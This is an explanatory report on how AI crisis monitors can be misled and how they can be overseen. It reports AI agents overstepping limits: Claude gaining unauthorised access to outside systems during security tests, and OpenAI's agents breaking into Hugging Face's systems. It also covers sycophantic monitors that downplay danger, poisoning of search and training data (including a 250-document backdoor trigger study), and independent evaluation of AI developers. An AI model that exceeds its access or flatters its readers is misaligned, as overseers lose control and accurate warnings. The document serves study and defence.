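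Lu and Zhang also changed the publisher's name. The same articles shifted the standard system's forecasts by 21.5 points when labelled as coming from major news agencies, 21.2 points for obscure sites, and 21.4 points for the outlets that appeared most often in the archive. The publisher's name may affect larger models more, but Zhang and Stadie did not test this.

### Chatbots and the Pravda network

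The forecasting experiments used staged attacks. The best-known evidence of a real campaign is NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard rates news sites and sells data on false claims to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Its report describes the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. The network published around 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its English sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month. This suggests that the articles are meant for search engines and AI systems rather than people.

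NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce propaganda. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% rebutted it and 18.22% did neither. NewsGuard counted an answer as repeating a claim even if it also advised caution. Only 56 answers linked to a false story on a Pravda site, so the 33.55% figure does not measure the network's influence. A chatbot may have found the claim elsewhere or gone along with the question.

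*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*, 2025) reports a much smaller problem. The researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots in April 2025 and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for choosing obscure questions designed to get round the chatbots' safeguards.

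Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations of Pravda sites to data voids, topics on which little reliable information exists, rather than to Russian manipulation. Their five prompts from NewsGuard produced 14 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, the five on very specific claims from Pravda stories produced the other 20, and the three on claims that major outlets had widely debunked produced none. They argue that successful manipulation would have shown up across all kinds of prompts.

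That doesn't follow, because a campaign that floods the web will succeed first on topics where it has no competition, so the pattern they found fits both explanations. They accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but think the Pravda network is too indiscriminate to be doing so. The disagreement matters for assigning blame, but it matters less to a monitor's operator, who gets a false report either way. The Harvard result is still a useful corrective because it suggests chatbots seldom repeat such claims when good sources are available.

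The problem persisted in NewsGuard's later audits. NewsGuard (2025) reported in September 2025 that leading chatbots repeated false news claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that developers had made the chatbots decline fewer questions and let them search the web. Both changes improved some answers and made others worse. In January 2026 the rate was just over 28% for 11 chatbots, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). These figures are a poor guide to trends because each audit tests different claims.

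*Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) describes a NewsGuard audit of the free version of Claude, which had done best in NewsGuard's seven previous audits. Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in 3 of 20 answers to questions that a typical user might ask. NewsGuard called this a sharp increase, but with so few questions the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 38%. In one answer, Claude wrongly confirmed that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers deserting in France. It cited a Pravda site instead of the magazine, which had published no such report. A monitor that looked for the original report would have had good reason to doubt the claim.

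### Why a new crisis is a gap in coverage

Chatbots do better on events that many outlets have covered. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes NewsGuard's tests on the massacre of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, which received heavy coverage in many languages. Every chatbot except China's DeepSeek correctly identified the massacre as a Russian atrocity. But several chatbots repeated a story that a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike. Russian state media had invented him, and a search for his name would find almost nothing besides the false story.

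The first morning of a crisis is more like the story of the pilot than like Bucha, because there is little accurate coverage to outnumber false reports. If three false articles blame the missing rents on routine bank maintenance and one local newspaper has reported the real problem, three-quarters of the coverage is false. A week later, when there are 300 accurate articles, the same three make up about 1%. When false articles made up at least 75% of the documents that Lu and Zhang's standard system kept, they shifted its forecasts by an average of 39 points, compared with 21.5 points overall.

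A few false reports therefore have the most influence when an early warning would be most valuable. Zhang and Stadie found a related effect on questions from a forecasting benchmark. A false article reversed 72% of the forecasts that disagreed with it when the question covered the next 7 days, compared with 54% when it covered the next 30.

NewsGuard's monthly results also fit this explanation. In June 2025, a month that included the Israel-Iran war and the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers, NewsGuard (2025) found that 11 chatbots failed to rebut false claims 40% of the time. This figure includes answers that neither repeated nor rebutted the claim. The rate fell to 25% the next month, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). Differences in the claims tested each month could explain the drop just as well.

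AI systems can answer questions about new events correctly when a reliable article exists. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC News stories. The best three were right more than 93% of the time. In 39% of the wrong answers, the chatbot had failed to find relevant material, and in another 33% it had relied on a different source with different facts. The researchers note that the BBC is unusually trustworthy and easy to search, so results might be worse with less prominent outlets. All six chatbots did worst on questions from the BBC's Hindi service, often because they answered from English sources. AI monitors may therefore take longer to detect a crisis that starts in a country whose press is hard to search.

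Accuracy also fell sharply when the question itself contained a false detail. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), four models that had answered 88% to 96% of the ordinary questions correctly scored between 19% and 70% on altered ones, and the most vulnerable model accepted the invented detail 64% of the time. Models sometimes spotted the false detail and still answered incorrectly. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered 55% of the questions correctly, while Grok 4 flagged 59% and answered 70% correctly. An operator can avoid some of these errors by wording the monitor's questions neutrally. For example, the monitor can ask why rents are missing instead of how long the bank maintenance will last, since the second question assumes the false explanation is true.

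A single false story can also appear to come from several independent sources. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly cited Pravda sites and that chatbots were using Pravda content in their answers. A monitor that read a Pravda site, a Wikipedia article citing it and a post based on a chatbot's answer that drew on it could count one source as three.

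### Planted text in training data

An attacker who targets training data has to act long before the crisis, because developers train a model months before anyone uses it. Such an attack can't easily supply false details about an event nobody has foreseen, but it could teach a model a general falsehood, such as that a certain company's agents never fail, or a hidden response to a particular phrase. If several developers collect the same poisoned pages, the attack could affect all their monitors.

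Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many planted documents it takes to corrupt a language model. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase and otherwise wrote normally, but 100 documents were too few. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. This result contradicts the earlier assumption that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

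Souly and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish, a simple behaviour that an operator would notice at once. They did not test whether 250 documents could teach a model something subtler, such as rating a certain kind of incident as harmless, or whether the gibberish response would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, in which a trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

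Teaching a model a false fact seems to take more text. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers further trained existing models on invented documents, and a false fact typically took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 of them. Less plausible facts needed more documents.

Planted text must also get into the training set, and developers discard most of what they collect. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated how often text that outsiders add to web pages would pass through collection and filtering, and estimated that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed. At that rate, an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the data, which is a lot for one person but something an automated campaign could manage. Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text that favoured one company over a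 rival. The models showed the bias before further training, but later training on clean examples reduced it, especially in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model, and less than 15% in one with 709 million parameters.

Evidence that real campaigns have succeeded is mixed. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab also tested a large open model from Meta, but most of those pages appeared after Meta had finished collecting the model's training data, so the test can't show whether models absorb them. The model did reproduce a false article from RT, a Russian state outlet, almost word for word, but it reproduced nothing from another Russian campaign that had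 nearly 10,000 pages in the archive.

DFRLab argues that an operator can deal with a poisoned search by blocking the site, whereas poisoned training data requires an expensive full retrain. The German-switching experiment gives some reason to hope that further training on clean data would be enough, at least for simple behaviours. The operator would still have to discover the problem first, and ordinary tests would probably miss a hidden response to a rare phrase.

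### What the defences cost

Blocking known bad sites takes little effort but does not keep out every false report. NewsGuard points out that the Pravda network keeps adding new addresses and takes its stories from elsewhere. Sadeghi writes that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but were repeating the same claims from other Russian sources.

Zhang and Stadie tested a filter in which the forecasting model first reads each passage by itself and discards any it judges to be fabricated. The filter removed 99.7% of the false articles and cut the reversals on stock questions from 74% to 23%, about what chance would produce. But it also removed 34% of the genuine passages and 47% of the genuine articles that were new to the system. This is a serious drawback for a crisis monitor, because the first true report of a crisis also describes an event that no model can confirm. The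 filter caught only 35% of real articles in which one fact had been changed.

Another defence splits the archive into eight parts, makes a separate forecast from each part and reports the median. A single false article can affect only one of the eight forecasts, and the defence cut reversals from 82% to 14%. With four false articles, the protection largely failed. Lu and Zhang got similar results with a system that made a separate forecast from each document. One false article had almost no effect, but five shifted the forecast by 13 points. Their system also made the forecasts more accurate when there was no attack.

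Taking the median also filters out a true report that appears in only one source. If only one local newspaper has reported the misdirected rents, seven of the eight forecasts will show nothing wrong and the monitor will raise no alarm. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, splitting the archive reduced the response to genuine new articles by about a third. The method therefore better suits an operator who worries more about false alarms than about missed crises.

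The two defences worked better together and stopped attacks with four false articles of either type. Sixteen altered copies of a real article still reversed 18% of opposing forecasts, compared with 9% by chance. Without an attack, the combined defences discarded 39% of genuine passages and changed 29% of decisions, whereas running the system again changed 9%. Each forecast took 48 calls to a language model and its related filter. The operator must also control the archive to split it. The operator of a database that receives its articles from one supplier, as the OECD's AIM does, could probably split the archive, but the operator of a monitor that searches the open web could not.

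Operators can also accept only articles from approved publishers. When Lu and Zhang kept only the 2,000 most frequent publishers in their archive, false articles from unknown sites had no effect and accuracy did not fall. But the system identified publishers by a label that anyone could fake, and false articles with an approved name had their full effect. Lu and Zhang recommend signed feeds, in which a publisher attaches a digital signature that the monitor can check. Neither team tested signed feeds. A signature proves who published a text and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the text is true. In the payment crisis, a bank could sign a sincere statement based on its faulty logs. A list of approved publishers would also exclude the tenants whose posts might be the first sign of trouble.

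Zhang and Stadie suggest giving less weight to events that only one source has reported, and counting near-identical articles as one source. They have not measured how much genuine news this would discard. The first true report of a crisis also usually comes from a single source, so the rule would delay some real warnings.

An operator could instead respond to a single unconfirmed report of danger, for example by phoning a bank, but never cancel an alarm because of unconfirmed reassurance. Attackers could exploit this to cause false alarms, but each would take little effort to check. The check should use a different kind of evidence from the report, such as the balance of a landlord's account, just as missile warning systems use both satellites and radar.

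## Why auditors must be independent of those they audit

An AI monitor can read genuine evidence accurately and still give no useful warning if its operator doesn't want one, because the operator sets the alarm threshold and decides who sees the results. In the payment crisis, the banks make these choices for their own log monitors, and they would have to refund the money. Even a manager acting in good faith can tire of false alarms and raise the threshold, and the monitor will then miss more of the cases that would cost the bank money.

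A monitor with independence of interest avoids this problem, because its operator has nothing to gain from any particular finding. Accountants have long tried to secure this kind of independence. Investors rely on an outside firm to check a company's accounts, but the company pays that firm and usually hopes for a favourable report.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Auditors are independent in fact if their judgment is impartial, and independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would believe it is. An auditor who owns shares in a client but still judges its accounts impartially is independent in fact but not in appearance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires both. Under its rules, an auditor does not count as independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would doubt the auditor's impartiality.

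The rules cover the appearance of independence because nobody can observe an auditor's state of mind, and auditors may misjudge their own. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore describe an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged the accounting in several ambiguous cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the other half imagined working for a different company that did business with it. The first group was about 30% more likely to approve the accounting, even though no fee depended on their answers. Real fees might have a stronger effect, but real auditors also risk lawsuits if they are wrong.

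### Enron and the rules that followed

The American energy company Enron used partnerships to hide debts and inflate profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts every year. In late 2001 Enron cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by nearly $600 million, and filed for bankruptcy that December.

In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing and had charged $5.7 million for advice on some of Enron's partnerships, so its auditors were checking deals that their own firm had helped to arrange. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. A few weeks later, after Enron complained about an internal Andersen expert who had objected to some of its accounting, Andersen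 took the expert off Enron matters.

The people who carry out an audit can have more reason to please the client than their firm does. Economists had argued that a large audit firm would protect its reputation rather than indulge one client, and the $52 million Enron paid Andersen was only about 0.6% of the firm's worldwide revenue of $9.3 billion. But Enron was the largest client of Andersen's Houston office, and the partners there had far more to lose from offending it than the firm as a whole did. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice and it gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed. Similarly, an AI company may have every reason to want an honest monitor, while a team that can launch its product only if the monitor reports no problems that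 week does not.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from keeping a client's books, designing its financial systems, valuing its assets or running its internal audit. These bans keep auditors from checking their own work, because someone who made a mistake may repeat the reasoning that led to it or want to hide it.

Limits on consulting address a different failure, in which an auditor approves doubtful accounts to protect more profitable work. US law requires a committee of the client's directors to approve any consulting that remains legal. The European Union caps the fees for such work at 70% of the average audit fee over three years. In 2000, the consulting fees Enron paid its auditor were 108% of its audit fees.

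The lead partner on a US audit must also step aside after five years, because people become less willing to challenge each other the longer they work together. This rule would not have helped at Enron, where David Duncan had led the audit only since 1997. It also has a drawback, since a new partner knows less about the client.

Finally, the act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors. Before that, the large firms reviewed one another, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review at about the time Enron collapsed. The new board inspects the largest firms every year and can read the evidence behind an audit, which the public never sees. In 2023 its inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46% of the audits they examined. The inspectors select some audits because they are risky, so the figure for all audits is probably lower.

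It is harder to show that each rule works. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no link between an auditor's consulting fees and its willingness to warn that a client might fail. But companies choose their auditors and how much consulting to buy, so such comparisons may mix the effect of the fees with other differences between companies. Under all of these rules, the company still pays for its own audit.

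### A randomised trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay the auditor comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, some factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and left one under the old system.

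In the other group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but re-checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors in the reformed group were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful under the new one, so they evidently knew how to measure pollution correctly but had lacked a reason to report the true readings.

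Pollution fell too, by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much plants typically differ). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose if the regulator knew how much they polluted.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment without re-checks might have produced auditors with no reason to please the plant but also no reason to work hard. The auditors' work was also unusually easy to check, because an engineer can measure a chimney again the same week. Nobody can check in this way whether a developer was right to call the risk of a catastrophe low.

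A regulator could check for misdirected rent payments by phoning a random sample of landlords and asking whether the money had arrived. If 1% of payments were going astray, 300 calls would find at least one case about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The callers would not need to understand the agents, read their logs or trust the banks.

### A developer that watches its own agents

A developer that uses its own model to monitor its agents is auditing its own work, which accounting rules forbid auditors to do. The model may make the same mistakes as the agents, a damaging finding would hurt the developer, and the model may favour the company that trained it. The table shows what the accounting rules would require of AI monitors.

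| Audit rule | Equivalent for an AI monitor |
|---|---|
| No auditing of one's own work | Someone other than the agents' developer runs at least one monitor, on a different model |
| Limits on consulting | The monitor's vendor earns little or nothing from selling the agents |
| Partner rotation | The people who set thresholds and review alarms change every few years |
| Outside inspection | A third party re-checks a random sample of the cases that the monitor cleared |

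Developers do check their own work in this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the danger from the company's models and includes Claude's review of the assessment. Anthropic also used AI to look for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an AI-assisted search identified about 141,000 relevant transcripts, and a scan of them found three incidents. While assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, and they found a fourth incident.

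Nothing suggests that the search missed those transcripts to protect Anthropic. But the company found the gap because it had to hand its records to someone else, which is an ordinary benefit of an outside audit. The developer's own monitor is still worth having, just as companies benefit from internal auditors, who know the business and can act quickly. The law only forbids companies from substituting them for the external audit.

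### An outside auditor with the developer's model

Suppose a regulator hires an outside auditor to look for misdirected payments made by a bank's AI agents, and the auditor reads the logs with the same model that runs the agents. The auditor gains nothing by approving the payments, but its model may repeat the agents' mistakes, such as taking a stranger's account for a landlord's. An honest auditor could therefore assure the regulator that payments were correct when they were not. If the bank instead read its own logs with an unrelated model, that model would be less likely to repeat the agents' mistakes, but the bank would still have an interest in approving the payments.

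Outside evaluators may easily end up using a company's own AI to evaluate that company. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, relies on donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates. But according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, these companies give METR free use of their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An evaluator with thousands of transcripts to read has good reason to use AI, and the best available model may belong to the company under review.

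Such an auditor could have a second company's model read the same records, although errors are correlated across companies too. People could also read a random sample of the transcripts the model cleared. This works for common failures, as with the calls to landlords, but not for rare ones. When Anthropic later widened its search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged. If people read 300 of those at random and found nothing, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% contained a problem, but 1% would be 92,000 transcripts. For rare incidents, the auditor needs other evidence, such as access records from the systems Claude might have entered.

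### What METR found at Anthropic

An outside evaluator can find weaknesses in a company's evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models could automate research, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence that emerged later, including its own tests.

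The October review concerned misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the August report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

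METR read an internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator who relied on the public version would therefore have trusted the AI monitors too much. The examples remain private, so outsiders cannot judge how much weight they deserve.

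The terms of this review were poor by accounting standards. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication or remove any part of the text. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. That is good evidence that they were independent in fact, but an auditor is not independent in appearance if the client can suppress the report.

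METR had much better access for its next project, which studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From mid-August to late October, it studied internal data and interviewed staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

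METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence behind them. Brinsa quotes METR's complaint that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

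The subject of the review may explain the extent of the redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk of AI agents escaping control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Methods for speeding up research are more valuable to a competitor than information about that risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on those grounds.

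METR also compared the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and considered it more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was technically defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2.

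In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The timing does not prove that the review prompted the announcement.

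### Whether METR is independent enough

The blogger Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. Gyges also considers METR too small for the task and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

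METR has nevertheless published several findings that Anthropic would probably have preferred to avoid, which is hard to explain if METR simply serves the company. METR's dependence on developers for access is a stronger objection, because METR has admitted that it matters. METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Singh (2026) reports in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that METR acknowledged that concern about whether developers would invite future investigations influenced how it drafted and redacted its report. METR stood by its main conclusions. The agreed scope also excluded the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and the fixes it planned.

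An evaluator that takes no fee can still have a reason to please the company it evaluates. METR depends on AI companies for access, much as the auditors in Gujarat depended on the firms they audited for the next year's contract. Paying evaluators from a central fund would not solve this problem unless companies also lost the power to refuse them.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, proposes a different safeguard. Evaluators would publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists could judge both the conclusions and the evaluators. A company would then gain less from choosing a friendly evaluator. Publication can partly make up for a lack of independence in appearance, because readers who can check the evidence don't have to trust the person who collected it.

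This approach is limited because the public can't check METR's conclusions against the material covered by the November redactions. Financial auditors don't publish their evidence either, but government-backed inspectors can read it. An inspector with the right to see what Anthropic redacted could tell the public whether METR's conclusions followed from it, without giving competitors the details.

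### Promises of access and proposed laws

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI made a similar promise. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that the company had begun giving METR such access, was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face, among others. Several companies, including Anthropic, had signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

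Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate, which matches a basic accounting rule. But Anthropic still chooses its own evaluators, just as the factories in Gujarat chose their own auditors. Banks, by contrast, cannot dismiss their supervisors.

Legislation could remove that choice. Singh reports that in September OpenAI endorsed a provision for mandatory independent verification then in the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan. A leaked draft from Anthropic was a variation on the same bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and objects that it would have overridden much state law.

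None of this was law in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the revised FRONTIER Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department but set no binding federal safety standards. A separate discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

The lack of standards matters because auditors need criteria to check against. An accountant, for example, can check whether a company recorded a sale in the year the rules required. Cotra argues that AI companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify or disprove, and that investigators should focus on producing evidence first. A standard for AI monitors could start with measurable requirements, such as a maximum miss rate on staged incidents.

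### What insiders know that outsiders do not

Developers can reply that independence is of little use without knowledge of the system. Their engineers know what a normal log looks like, which alarms turned out to be harmless and what changed in last week's update. An outsider may need months to learn this. METR did not request or receive access to try Anthropic's unreleased models for its November assessment, so it relied on the company's records and staff. Singh notes that in the Hugging Face investigation, METR used AI to analyse more than a thousand transcripts and found the results difficult to verify in the time available.

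Skilled evaluators are also scarce. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with EU law, asks developers of the most advanced models to use independent outside evaluators unless they have searched and cannot find a qualified one. The Gujarat reforms worked because the auditors already knew how to measure pollution. Better incentives will help less if evaluators do not know how to recognise a dangerous model.

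Outside reviews are also slow. METR's November assessment took about eleven weeks, while the payment crisis develops in an afternoon. An auditor can check in advance whether a bank's monitor works and who receives its alarms, but the first warning will probably have to come from a monitor already running inside the bank.

An insider can recognise a problem and still be unable to get it properly investigated, as happened at Enron. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president who had previously worked for Andersen, warned Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the company might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals". She understood the problem months before the public did. Lay passed her warning to Enron's usual law firm, Vinson & Elkins, which had advised on some of the deals in question. The firm concluded that no wider investigation was necessary, and Enron was bankrupt within four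 months of the warning. A bank's engineers may likewise be the first to understand why rents are going missing, so a regulator could require serious alarms from the bank's monitor to reach the regulator's staff at the same time as the bank's managers.

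## Monitors that play down danger

A monitor can find evidence of a crisis and report it directly to a regulator, but still understate the danger. The report of "isolated payment errors" in the payment crisis is one example.

Three causes could produce that wording. One is sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what its reader seems to want at the expense of accuracy. For example, the official may have asked the monitor to confirm that the missing rents are just a glitch. Another is leniency when a harsh verdict would have consequences, for example if the monitor was told in its instructions that a high severity rating will halt the agents at every bank. The model may also have preferences of its own, such as favouring the company that developed it. "Preference" here means a consistent pattern in the model's answers, whether or not the model feels anything.

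An operator can tell these causes apart by running the monitor many times on the same logs and changing one detail at a time.

| Cause | Detail to change | Sign of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The reader's stated opinion | Severity follows the opinion |
| Leniency from consequences | What a high rating will lead to | Severity falls when the result is drastic |
| The model's own preferences | The company responsible | Severity is lower for a favoured company |

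*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for sycophancy: the user gives a cue, such as an opinion or a leading question; the model's answer shifts towards that cue; and the shift makes the answer less sound. Leaving out or softening a correction can meet these conditions, as can open agreement, but politeness alone does not. The phrase "isolated payment errors" would therefore be sycophantic if the monitor had chosen it because of the official's hint, even though each error is real.

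### How human approval can train a model to flatter

Developers usually train a chatbot first to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then to give answers people prefer. A common method for the last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a separate reward model to predict which of two answers people would choose, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how this training can turn a bias in people's choices into a stronger bias in the chatbot.

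A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose people choose an agreeable answer over an equally good but blunter one 55% of the time. In the standard model of such comparisons, the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds:

reward difference = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2

Training that fully optimises this reward multiplies the chatbot's odds of giving the agreeable answer by e^(0.2/β), where β sets how strongly the training holds the chatbot to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds rise more than sevenfold. A chatbot that gave the agreeable answer half the time before training would then give it about 88% of the time, even though people preferred that answer only slightly.

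The best-known failure of this kind involved an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in late April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

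The checks before the release failed too. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' positive reactions. A regulator could make the same mistake by asking officials how satisfied they are with a monitor's reports, since they may be most satisfied with the reports that give them the least to do.

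### Whether approval is the main cause

Training on human approval may contribute less to sycophancy than this history suggests. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three small models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. On three tests of sycophancy, the versions trained only to imitate example answers scored at least 92% as high as the versions trained on preferences. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

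This evidence suggests that much of the problem starts at an earlier stage, but it does not rule out human approval as a cause, because developers often take example answers from existing chatbots that may already have learned to please people. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons. People more often preferred the more agreeable of two answers, but the gap was only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, respectively. It was often largest when the user was right, where agreeing is not sycophancy.

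The same team also found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. An operator who buys a finished model cannot change its training, but can usually keep a profile of the official out of the monitor's instructions.

### Sycophancy in 2026

Sycophancy remains common, though it does not seem to be getting worse. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money or whether to share it. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. The researchers also sent their standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. These models were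 similarly sycophantic on average, and sycophancy was no higher in newer models.

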